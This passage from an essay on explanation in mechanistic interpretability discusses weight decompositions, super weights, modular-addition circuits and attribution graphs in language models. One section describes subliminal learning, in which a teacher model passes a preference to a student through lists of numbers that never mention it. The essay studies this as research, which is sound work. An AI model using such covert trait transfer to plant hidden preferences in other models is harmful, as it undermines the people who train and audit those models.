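Half of the test uses random strengths, and the other half uses an adversary, a search procedure for finding the permitted strengths that change the predictions most. SPD used only random strengths, which seldom include the worst combinations. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without the adversary and applied it afterwards, it could find combinations that did much more damage than random ones.

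Two penalties keep the description simple. One grows with the total importance of all the pieces, which keeps the second network from rating every piece as important. The other applies to pieces that matter very often, and the penalty for one piece needed half the time is larger than the combined penalty for two pieces each needed a quarter of the time. This makes the method less likely to merge unrelated jobs into one piece.

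### A lookup table in disguise

Bushnaq and colleagues use an imaginary case to show why removing all the unimportant pieces at once is too weak a test. Suppose someone invents a separate set of weights for each training text, chosen to reproduce the original model's output on that text. Each set counts as important only for its own text. One last piece, which is never important, makes all the pieces add up to the original weights.

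This decomposition is only a table of texts and answers. Its inventor didn't have to look inside the model, and it would be no help with a new text. It still looks excellent because the pieces add up correctly, every text needs only one of them, and removing all the others leaves the output exactly right.

A decomposition that gives each text its own piece fails once other combinations of pieces are allowed, because a few hundred pieces for other texts, if left on, interfere with the one meant to produce the answer. In a good decomposition, switching unneeded pieces on or off doesn't change the answer.

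This also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of pieces explains a model's answer to one text and a second set explains its answer to another, a model with both sets should still give both answers. In principle, researchers could start with single answers and work up to an account of how the model closes brackets, and eventually of everything it does.

Yet a network can fail the strictest version of the test merely because it contains many small circuits that are idle on a given input but still add a little noise. This noise normally averages out, but an adversary could remove every idle circuit that pushes the output down and keep every one that pushes it up. To prevent this when they evaluate a decomposition, the researchers make the adversary use the same strengths for a whole batch of texts. They say they don't know how much resistance to the adversary is enough.

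### What happened in a language model

The model had 67 million parameters and four layers. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 weight matrices, which contain about 28 million of the parameters, and left out the matrices that convert tokens into activations and back. They allowed up to 38,912 pieces. The method used 9,972 in total and an average of 205 at any one position.

The number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count, when the researchers varied the number allowed from half to four times the original. Transcoders, in contrast, used nearly all the units they were given. This suggests that the number of pieces in use depends more on the model than on the researchers' settings.

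To measure how much of the model's ability the pieces preserve, the researchers compared the decomposed model with the original at earlier points in its training. A score of 10% means that the decomposed model predicts text only as well as the original did after a tenth of its training.

| Version of the model | Prediction error | Share of training recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
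| All pieces, without the leftover | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each piece at a strength equal to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The errors look similar because language models make most of their progress early and then improve slowly. But the later improvements matter too, and the pieces that are supposed to explain each answer lose most of them. By the same measure, a method that models activations recovered 10% when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4, so VPD may be doing comparatively well, though the models are too different for a firm comparison.

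The adversary's results point to a bigger problem. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far it could move the model's predictions by turning down only the supposedly unimportant pieces. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Some of this may be the harmless noise described above, but the researchers think a decomposition could be considerably more robust. Until one is, calling a piece "unimportant" means only that it is unimportant in most combinations.

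Repeating the procedure from a different random start also gave rather different pieces. The researchers matched each piece with the most similar one from another run, on a scale from 0 (unrelated directions) to 1 (identical directions). The average similarity was about 0.5 for the read and write directions separately and 0.28 for whole pieces. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.6 to 0.8. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that networks contain implicit explanations for researchers to extract. If there are many equally faithful decompositions, it would be unclear which of them the network contains.

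### Changing a model by hand

Despite these problems, many of the pieces have recognisable functions. One matters mostly on forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and another on the word "it". In one case study, the model had to close an angle bracket after the letters u and v, and gave the right symbol a probability of 0.547. Removing one piece reduced this to 0.158, removing another reduced it to 0.243, and removing both reduced it to 0.046. The model then favoured other symbols, such as a round bracket. This is the kind of what-if knowledge that Páez asks for, and it is much more specific than finding that a game no longer starts.

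Bushnaq and colleagues also rewrote part of the model by hand. They found six pieces that become active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley, but rarely on colons elsewhere. They changed the write direction of one of these pieces so that it strongly favoured the letter "o". The edited model then tended to turn emoticons into surprised faces.

The researchers call the example cherry-picked, and ordinary training could work better. A small addition to the weights, trained on 947 examples, produced the surprised face with fewer side effects than the edit. When trained on only ten examples, it did better than the edit on the text around the emoticons but worse on other text. So the edit shows that the researchers found weights that help the model complete emoticons, but it isn't yet a better way to change models than ordinary training.

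Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, provide a stronger test. Their version of the method decomposes only the parts of a model that handle chosen inputs. They applied it to a larger model, with 12 layers and 85 million parameters outside the token tables, and chose two common lines of Python code as inputs. Programmers usually abbreviate the software libraries numpy and pandas to "np" and "pd", and the model had learned to complete the lines with these abbreviations.

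The method found 248 pieces. Vigouroux and Sharkey picked two pairs, each with one piece specific to numpy and one specific to pandas, and exchanged the write directions within each pair. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions for most other text hardly changed. They tried only these two pairs. The procedure had not trained the pieces to keep working after such an exchange, so the result is good evidence that the pieces do what the researchers thought.

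They also extracted the parts of Bushnaq and colleagues' model that handle CSS, the language that controls how web pages look. The extraction used 1,638 pieces and about 7% of the computation needed for the full decomposition. With only these pieces, the model still handled CSS fairly well but tended to repeatedly output "the" when given English text.

Vigouroux and Sharkey note that short memorised phrases are relatively easy to edit. If a network has several mechanisms for the same task, the method may also find only some of them, just as a test of necessity can miss a unit that has a backup. In a LessWrong post also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the VPD researchers say their approach is more or less ready for models that people care about. But the model they studied is tiny by current standards, and they acknowledge that VPD would have trouble separating circuits that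 are always active together.

### Weights, or groups of weights?

These experiments support the view that an explanation can be built from parameters. The pieces consist of weights, add up almost exactly to the original weights, and let researchers change the model's behavior in ways they predicted. But no single weight plays a part in the explanation, which fits Zednik's doubts about citing single parameters. The numpy experiment suggests that many parameters together can explain something.

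The gain comes from considering only a small part of the model at a time. Writing out the 205 pieces used at an average position would take at most 790,000 numbers, less than 3% of the 28 million decomposed weights. Writing out all 9,972 pieces would take between 15 and 38 million numbers, depending on which matrices they come from, so a description of the whole model is about as long as the original list of weights. This fits both Lillicrap and Kording's doubts about explaining whole networks and the reply that explaining a single answer may take far less.

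Someone also has to know which 205 pieces to look at, which is a separate problem from having the right pieces. The network that predicts their importance has about 540 million parameters, judging by its published dimensions. That is eight times as many as the model it helps to explain, and nobody has explained how it works. This is a limited problem, because researchers can check its choices by removing pieces from the model and seeing what happens.

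The decomposition also leaves out an important part of the computation. In the lamp network, the first matrix is a single piece that counts how many switches are up. Exclusive-or appears only after that, when each hidden unit adds its own bias and replaces negative numbers with zero. Similarly, Bushnaq and colleagues can trace how strongly one piece influences another, but they have only begun to study how pieces combine inside the non-linear units. They say this makes their explanations incomplete.

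Finally, it is hard to explain what a piece does in terms of its weights alone. The emoticon piece is 3,840 numbers, and we can understand it because it responds to a pattern of activations that occurs when someone has started to type an emoticon. The weights show what the model does with that pattern, but we need to know the pattern to see what the weights are for. A developer repairing Zednik's imaginary loan system would need to find both the relevant pattern and the weights that respond to it.

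## Which behaviours depend on low-level detail?

Setting one parameter to zero can make a language model with nearly seven billion parameters unable to write sentences. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed this with Meta's open model Llama-7B in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, and called the parameter a *super weight*. They also zeroed 7,000 other large weights, some larger than the super weight, and the model hardly got worse.

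| Version of Llama-7B | Average score on seven tests | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1% | 5.7 |
| Without 7,000 other large weights | 69.2% | 6.1 |
| Without the super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Without the super weight, but with its largest effect restored | 50.1% | 721 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. At a perplexity of 6, a model is about as uncertain as someone guessing among six equally likely words.

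The super weight sits in an early layer, where it multiplies the unusually large activation of one hidden unit to produce an enormous value. The model keeps a list of numbers, called channels, for every token, and each layer adds its output to that list. The enormous value therefore stays in its channel through the later layers, whatever the prompt is. Without the super weight, this value shrinks by 75% and the model shifts probability towards very common words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%, while the top prediction without the super weight was "the", at 9%.

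### Does the weight explain the collapse?

The super weight is the only difference between the damaged copy and the original, so it explains why only the damaged copy fails, but not why the model needs that weight. Jonas and Kording had the same problem with their list of transistors that Donkey Kong could not run without.

A better explanation came from research on why language models pay so much attention to the first token of a text. (Attention is the operation that brings information from earlier tokens to later ones.) Yu and colleagues list the super weight of Llama-2-7B as the connection from hidden unit 7890 to channel 2533. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found the same unit and channel in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*. Attention averages over earlier tokens, but the first token has none, so its activations vary more than those of later tokens. Unit 7890 responds strongly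 to this greater variation, and its few large outgoing weights send the result into channels such as 2533. Later layers then give the first token most of their attention. When Li and colleagues stopped a later token from attending to anything before it, that token began to attract attention in the same way.

The location of the weight seems to depend on chance during training. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three versions of one model that differed only in random seed. The three channels with the largest values were different in every version. An explanation that describes what channel 2533 does, instead of naming it, therefore applies to many models rather than one. Even that role may be unnecessary. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, suppressed a network's enormous activations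 by changing how it rescales activations, without making it worse at language.

Yu and colleagues also ran what amounts to a test of conditional irrelevance. They removed the super weight but put the enormous activation back by hand. If the weight had no other effect, the model should have recovered fully, but it regained only about 42% of the lost accuracy. (Even that figure is uncertain, because two of the seven scores match the original model's to the second decimal place, which may be a copying error.)

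So an explanation that cites only this activation leaves out something that matters, but other activations could supply it. The weight affects the output only through one channel, which it feeds at every token. Restoring that channel at every token would necessarily have made the weight irrelevant to the output.

A developer can know that a weight matters without knowing how to change it. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) trained a model called OLMo-1B on multiple-choice science questions while adjusting only 4,096 weights. When they adjusted weights they had classed as super weights, by a much looser criterion than Yu and colleagues used, accuracy fell from 61% to 26%, which is close to guessing. When they adjusted 4,096 other weights chosen at random from the same kind of layer, accuracy rose to 64%, though they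 tried this only once.

### Do newer models have super weights?

Subramanian and colleagues confirmed the collapse in all five models for which they used Yu and colleagues' coordinates. In OLMo-1B, for example, zeroing two weights raised perplexity from 13 to almost 48,000. In five other models, including some from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, zeroing the two largest weights had no effect. They conclude that the phenomenon is not universal. But size is a poor guide to which weights matter, as the 7,000 harmless weights in Llama-7B had already shown, so these last five models may have undiscovered super weights.

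Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, used the better method of looking for layers where both the input and the output contain a spike. He applied it to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks. All of the models had candidate super weights, but only Qwen3-MoE produced gibberish when he removed them. He suspects, but did not test, that the others spread their computation more evenly.

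Models can also depend on parts larger than a single weight. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) covers 21 models with up to 72 billion parameters and reports that disabling as few as three units can wreck one. The largest activations are much smaller in some recent models, however. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) reports a peak of 35,328 in Qwen3-32B but 167 in Qwen3.5-27B. Such models may no longer depend on single weights, but someone would have to remove weights to find out.

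### A preference hidden in numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that one language model can pass a trait to another through data that never mention it. They called this *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love a certain animal.
2. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything else.
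3. They train a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

The meaning of the data cannot explain this. If the lists carried a message about wolves, any model that could read them should pick it up, but Cloud and colleagues found no such effect when the teacher and student started from different random weights. The kind of data was the same, so the difference had to come from how the student's parameters were related to the teacher's. Shuffling the numbers among the replies also removed most of the effect, although the shuffled lists had no less to do with animals than the originals.

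Cloud and colleagues explained the effect with an argument about gradients, the rates at which a model's output changes with its parameters. In outline, suppose the teacher and student start with the same parameters, and learning to love wolves changes the teacher's by a small amount d. For some input, let g be the list of gradients. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g·d, which is each gradient times the matching change, added up. Training the student to copy this output changes its parameters by

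step = η·(g·d)·g,

where η is a small positive number. To see whether the step goes in the teacher's direction, we can multiply it by d in the same way:

step·d = η·(g·d)² ≥ 0.

A square is never negative, so the step never takes the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. For example, if d = (0.1, 0), g = (1, 2) and η = 0.1, the outputs differ by 0.1 and the step is (0.01, 0.02). The student's first parameter rises, as the teacher's did. A student with different starting parameters might have the gradients (−1, 2) instead, and would lower its first parameter by 0.01 to close the same gap.

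This argument covers one small training step, while real training takes many. But it also fits a case that involves no language. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses a small network that learns to recognise handwritten digits and has extra outputs that play no part in the task. A student with the same starting weights then learns to copy only the extra outputs, on images of random noise, and becomes able to recognise digits it has never seen.

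### How much does a shared start matter?

Tang, Anand and Paulo tested the effect in two families of small models (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026). They counted how often a student came to favour the teacher's animal more than every control student did, and measured how much its preference typically rose in those cases.

| What teacher and student shared | Students above all controls | Typical rise (percentage points) |
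|---|---|---|
| Pythia: everything (copies of one model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: starting weights, but not order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: everything (copies of one model) | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: starting weights, but not training text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: training text, but not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
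| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |

In both families, transfer was by far the strongest between copies of one model. The gradient argument predicts this, because it requires teacher and student to share a starting point when their training diverges, and only copies of a finished model do. Sharing only the original random weights helped in Pythia but not in OLMo. The argument gives no reason to expect transfer between models with different designs, but Tang and colleagues found some between Pythia and OLMo. A shared starting point therefore makes transfer much stronger but is not necessary for it.

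They also found that some of the signal is simple. They replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher had begun a reply with each number. These lists still produced 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. An environmental pattern is therefore part of the explanation, but the pattern is in numbers, and something inside the student must turn it into a liking for an animal.

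A teacher model instructed to love cats can pass that preference to a student model trained on numbers the teacher generates. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to a shift in activations. The instruction shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction, and training on the numbers shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. When the researchers removed this shift from the teacher, its numbers transmitted almost nothing, but adding the shift without any instruction was enough to transmit the preference. Undoing the corresponding shift in a trained student removed more than half of its new preference. The explanation also predicts when transmission will fail. For four of the 16 animals tested, adding the shift did not make the model favour the animal, and none of these preferences passed to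 a student.

This is a good explanation in terms of a representation, and it is much shorter than a list of changed weights, but it still needs lower-level facts. The same shift affects numbers differently in different models, which is why Blank and colleagues expect little transfer between models. Details of the training procedure also matter, though researchers disagree about which. Both Blank and colleagues and Nief and colleagues saw the effect when they trained students with LoRA, which adds a small correction to each weight matrix, but not when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues, however, saw it when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model. According to *Subliminal Steering* (2026), another researcher found it with LoRA corrections of every size once he adjusted the training settings.

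### Same weights, different answers

A model's parameters and input do not always determine its answer, because computers round most numbers and the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 100.8 to 101. In practice, the order can depend on the type of chip, the number of chips, and how many requests the machine handles at once.

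*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports tests of 12 such combinations. With 16-bit numbers, the models' accuracy and the length of their answers varied, even though the models always picked the most probable next token rather than choosing at random. Models that reason at length before answering varied more than others. With the more precise 32-bit numbers, the variation nearly disappeared. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) offers a faster remedy for differences between levels of precision, which slows a model down by less than 4% but doesn't guarantee identical outputs.

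Rounding errors are tiny, so they matter mainly when two tokens are almost equally probable and an error can change which one the model picks. The model then continues from a different text, and the rest of its answer can be very different.

Erasmus and colleagues wanted to deduce an output from the weights, the input and the rules of calculation. Their deduction would also have to include the rounding and the order of every addition, which Creel would count as part of run transparency. A higher-level explanation, such as "the model gave two words almost equal probability", can explain why a change of chip could alter the answer, but not why the model produced one word rather than the other.

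### Are these only exceptions?

A defender of higher-level explanations can accept all of this. The gas law fails at very high pressures, but people still use it to explain why balloons pop. Woodward allows for details that are irrelevant only under the conditions that usually occur. An account of how Llama-7B answers questions could likewise include the condition "as long as nobody zeroes the super weight", and people rarely zero it by accident. The best statements of these conditions are also fairly high-level, since they refer to near-ties between tokens, a channel with a certain role, or two copies of one model.

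Nobody knew these conditions in advance. Physicists understand gases well enough to predict roughly where the gas law will fail, but researchers studying networks have mostly found the limits only by encountering them, and have then had to revise them. Size turned out to be a poor way to find super weights. Wesel found that spikes work better, but some of the spikes he saw with a single prompt disappeared when he averaged over 100. The rule that subliminal learning requires a shared starting point had to be revised after about a year.

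Rare failures are also easy to miss. In *Rotated Robustness* (2026), researchers flipped a different random selection of bits in a small language model's stored weights in each of 500 trials. Most trials left the model close to normal, but perplexity rose above 100 in 26 of them and reached 6,442 in the worst. At that rate, someone who ran only 20 trials would have about a one in three chance of seeing no such failure, and might then reasonably conclude that the exact weights don't matter.

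The defender seems right about what a finished explanation should cite. For super weights and subliminal learning, the most informative account so far describes what some activations do and includes the parameters as conditions. But researchers discovered those conditions by changing weights, swapping models and retraining them. A new training run can also change the conditions, as it moved the channels McClendon and colleagues studied. Someone who explains a network without its parameters should therefore say which changes to the weights, training and hardware they have tried.

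## What do internal representations explain that parameters do not?

CLIP is an image model trained to match pictures from the internet with their accompanying text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook point out in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024) that ordinary tests had not revealed this problem. A heatmap would highlight the label without explaining why CLIP relies on it rather than the fruit. Researchers found the explanation in units inside the network that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Anyone who knows about these units can predict that other labels will also cause CLIP to misclassify objects.

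CLIP's parameters also determine its answer of "phone" for the labelled apple. But CLIP calculates that answer by the same rules it uses for a real phone, and the arithmetic doesn't show that one of the two answers is wrong. To explain the answer as a mistake, we have to say what the units represent.

### When does a state represent something?

To count as a representation, a state must carry information that the system uses, and the state must be capable of being wrong.

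A state can easily carry information that the network doesn't use. The pixels of a photograph, for example, carry information about everything visible in it, including things the network ignores. It is harder to establish that the network uses the information, because this requires showing that later steps depend on the state. The lamp network's hidden activations (1, 0) meet both conditions, because they indicate that exactly one switch is up and later steps depend on them.

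Suppose a sensor on the stairs breaks and reads "up" when both switches are down. The hidden activations are again (1, 0), and the network's output wrongly indicates that the lamp is lit. The state seems to misrepresent the switches, but it could also be correctly representing the sensor readings, in which case only the sensor is wrong. A common answer in philosophy is that a state represents whatever its function is to track. If training shaped the network to track switches, its states are about switches, even when a sensor fails. What a state represents therefore depends partly on facts outside the network.

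Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, calls this kind of representation *functional* because it concerns what a state does for the system. He contrasts it with the *relational* kind that philosophers discuss when studying scientific models. A scale model of a bridge represents the bridge relationally, and the representation is more detailed the more closely the model's parts correspond to those of the bridge. Explaining a network's behaviour requires only the functional kind.

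### From edges to trees

In 2018, the philosopher Cameron Buckner gave an account of how convolutional image networks could form representations of abstract categories. These networks apply the same detector for a small pattern, such as a vertical edge, to every part of an image. Many of them then keep only the strongest response in each small area. If an edge produces responses of 0, 0.9, 0.1 and 0 at four neighbouring places, the network passes on 0.9. It still passes on 0.9 if the edge moves one place to the right and the responses become 0, 0, 0.9 and 0.1. The next layer therefore receives a signal that an edge is present, but less information about its exact position.

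Later layers can combine edges into angles and angles into shapes, discarding some irrelevant variation at each step. Duede quotes Buckner, who describes abstract concepts as built up "from pixels and color channels to lines, angles, and shape".

Kästner and Crook describe how Chris Olah and colleagues traced a group of curve-detecting units through five layers and about 50,000 parameters of InceptionV1, an image classifier. The early units respond to edges, later ones combine these into lines, and the last combine lines into curves. The researchers also checked that the curve units respond to curves of any colour, filled or unfilled, not just to a few familiar curved objects. One of them then used this description to set the weights of a new curve detector by hand, and the new detector responded to images much as the original did. This is strong evidence that the description covers most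 of what matters for detecting curves.

Zednik relied on two studies from 2018, which are now part of the history of the subject. In one, David Bau and colleagues studied a network that generates pictures of churches. They looked for units that were active where trees appeared in the pictures. Switching these units off removed trees, and switching them on added trees, without spoiling the rest of the picture. The researchers could also remove ugly patches of texture by switching off the units that produced them. Zednik treats such units as *feature-detectors* if they respond reliably to a feature, if few other units do, and if they strongly affect the output. (He notes that "feature-generators" would be a better name here, since the network makes pictures.)

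In the other study, Dieuwke Hupkes and colleagues examined networks that read arithmetic expressions such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) from left to right. A network could use a *recursive* strategy, which works out each bracket when it closes, or a *cumulative* strategy, which keeps a running total and flips plus and minus signs where the brackets require it.

| After reading | Recursive: result so far | Cumulative: running total |
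|---|---|---|
| the 3 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 5 − 2 + 3 = 6 |
| the 7 | −1 + 7 = 6 | 6 − 7 = −1 |
| the whole expression | 5 − 6 = −1 | −1 |

Both strategies give the right answer, so the output can't show which one the network uses. Hupkes and colleagues trained a second network, a *diagnostic classifier*, to read each intermediate value from the first network's hidden activations. The results fitted the cumulative strategy better. This is good evidence about what information the activations carry, but weaker evidence that the network uses it. Zednik makes the related point that it is unclear how anyone could use a diagnostic classifier to change what the network does.

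### Adding on a circle

Researchers have come closest to a complete explanation of this kind with networks that add. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37. Hours on a clock work similarly, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

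Their main network has about 227,000 parameters, judging by its dimensions, but the explanation of how it works is much shorter. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the network as representing numbers as rotations and then combining the rotations.

For some whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents a as the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)) on a circle, and b in the same way. It then combines the two angles:

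cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. Here the angle is k(a + b − c)/113 turns. Because 113 is prime and k is between 1 and 112, this is a whole number only if a + b − c is a multiple of 113. Exactly one value of c from 0 to 112 meets this condition, and it is the right answer.

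With a single k, the right answer would score only slightly higher than some wrong ones. If k is 14, an answer that is off by 8 gives an angle of 112/113 of a turn and scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The network solves this problem by adding up the scores from five values of k.

| k | Score of the right answer | Score of an answer off by 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
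| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

(The table counts all five equally, while the real network gives some more weight than others.)

Nanda and colleagues found these waves in both the weights and the activations. The weights that turn hidden activations into scores are almost exactly a combination of cosine and sine waves at the five frequencies. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 mostly follow a single frequency. They then changed the network in ways that should be harmless if the explanation is right, and in one way that should severely damage its performance.

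| Change | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 hidden units with single-frequency formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the parts of the hidden activations that match cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) | 0.00000006 |
| Remove every other frequency from the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten combinations of hidden activations that carry the five frequencies | 5.27 |

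Random guessing gives an error of about 4.73, so the last change made the network worse than chance. Two of the other changes improved the network by removing leftovers that the explanation doesn't mention, so the explanation describes a network that adds slightly better than the one the researchers trained. The explanation accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores.

The explanation still uses parameters, since the waves cos(wc) and sin(wc) in the final step are patterns in the output weights. But it describes thousands of weights together as waves of five frequencies, and the exact value of any single weight hardly matters. Networks that started from different random values, or that used other primes, gave broadly similar results.

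Knowing about the waves also helped explain a puzzle about training. The network trained on only 30% of the possible pairs and soon got all of those right. It did badly on the rest until about 10,000 rounds of training, when it suddenly learned to add new pairs, a delayed improvement called *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network relied on the five frequencies at each stage. They found that it had built up the method gradually between rounds 1,400 and 9,400, while its results on new pairs stayed poor. The sudden improvement came when it discarded the answers it had memorised. Someone with a record of the weights had the data to discover this but, without knowing about the waves, would not have known to measure those five frequencies.

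### Clocks and pizzas

Networks can place numbers on a circle and still add them in different ways. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called the method of adding angles the "clock" and reported another, the "pizza", in networks that add modulo 59. A pizza network takes the midpoint between the points for a and b:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

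The part in the large brackets gives a direction that depends only on the sum. All pairs with the same answer therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, like a cut across a pizza. The factor in front determines how far the midpoint is from the centre, and it depends on how far apart a and b are. The score of each answer becomes

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

Unlike the clock, this method can't distinguish between sums when the two numbers being added are opposite each other. On a twelve-hour dial, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. Since 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite each other in these networks, but some pairs are nearly opposite.

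When Zhong and colleagues restricted one network to a single circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. The network failed on pairs that were nearly opposite on the circle, as the pizza formula predicts, and got only 33% of all answers right. With three circles it got 91% right, because pairs that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. A network that seemed to use the clock method got every answer right with three circles. Knowing which method a network uses therefore helps predict which sums it is likely to get wrong.

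McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from several remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, units with different frequencies respond to different sets of possible answers, and the right answer is the one that units of every frequency respond to. The comparison is approximate, because a prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by, and the units respond to nearby answers with varying strength.

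This account predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows slowly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues confirmed this for pizzas, clocks and simpler networks. They also replaced hidden units with simple waves in networks of up to four layers, often without loss of accuracy. So the account covers networks with different weights, sizes and designs. It is more informative than "they all add" because it describes what the units respond to and how the network combines them.

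The same group later questioned whether the clock occurs at all. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined hundreds of new networks and two that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In both clock and pizza networks, the inputs to each group of hidden units lay almost entirely on a flat disc, as midpoints would. The group concludes that the clock is possible in theory but that ordinary training does not produce it.

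If they are right, Nanda and colleagues' explanation passed demanding tests but still misdescribed an intermediate step. The tests supported the claim that the hidden layer ends up with the cosine and sine of the summed angle, but gave less evidence about how the layer computes them. The shared disc also does not explain every difference between the networks, since Zhong and colleagues' two networks performed differently with three circles. The abstract account better explains why so many networks learn to add, but a network's own version of the method matters more for predicting which pairs it will get wrong.

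Modular multiplication seemed to lack any such explanation. Researchers who looked for the waves used in addition found every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that they had been looking for the wrong waves. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3: 2 is 3², 4 is 3⁴ and 1 is 3⁶. To multiply 2 by 4, we can add the exponents 2 and 4 to get 3⁶, which is 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7. Arranging the numbers by exponent made a few frequencies stand out again. The network had turned multiplication into addition. So a failure to find a compact representation may only mean that nobody has looked for the right one.

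*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes a very different kind of network, an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures. It encodes the numbers as similar waves and also combines them with trigonometric identities.

### Tracing an answer through a language model

These explanations depended on mathematicians already knowing a lot about addition. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a language model should represent, and a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to describe the model's activations as combinations of many *sparse features*, only a few of which are active at a time. They work out what each feature stands for from the texts that activate it.

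The AI company Anthropic used such features in 2025 to trace how a model reaches an answer. *Circuit Tracing* describes the method, which builds on transcoders. A *cross-layer transcoder* replaces the model's layers of hidden units, and each of its features can contribute to several later layers. The researchers draw an *attribution graph* for a particular prompt. Its points are the active features, and its arrows show how strongly each feature contributes to others and to the answer.

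In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. In one case, they asked the model to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed features for Texas between the prompt and the answer, "Austin". When the researchers replaced the activity of the Texas features with that of features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore worked out the state as a separate step. Its answer alone could not show this, because it might have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a blog post about the research, Willison (2025) highlights the finding that the same prompt in three languages activates similar circuits.

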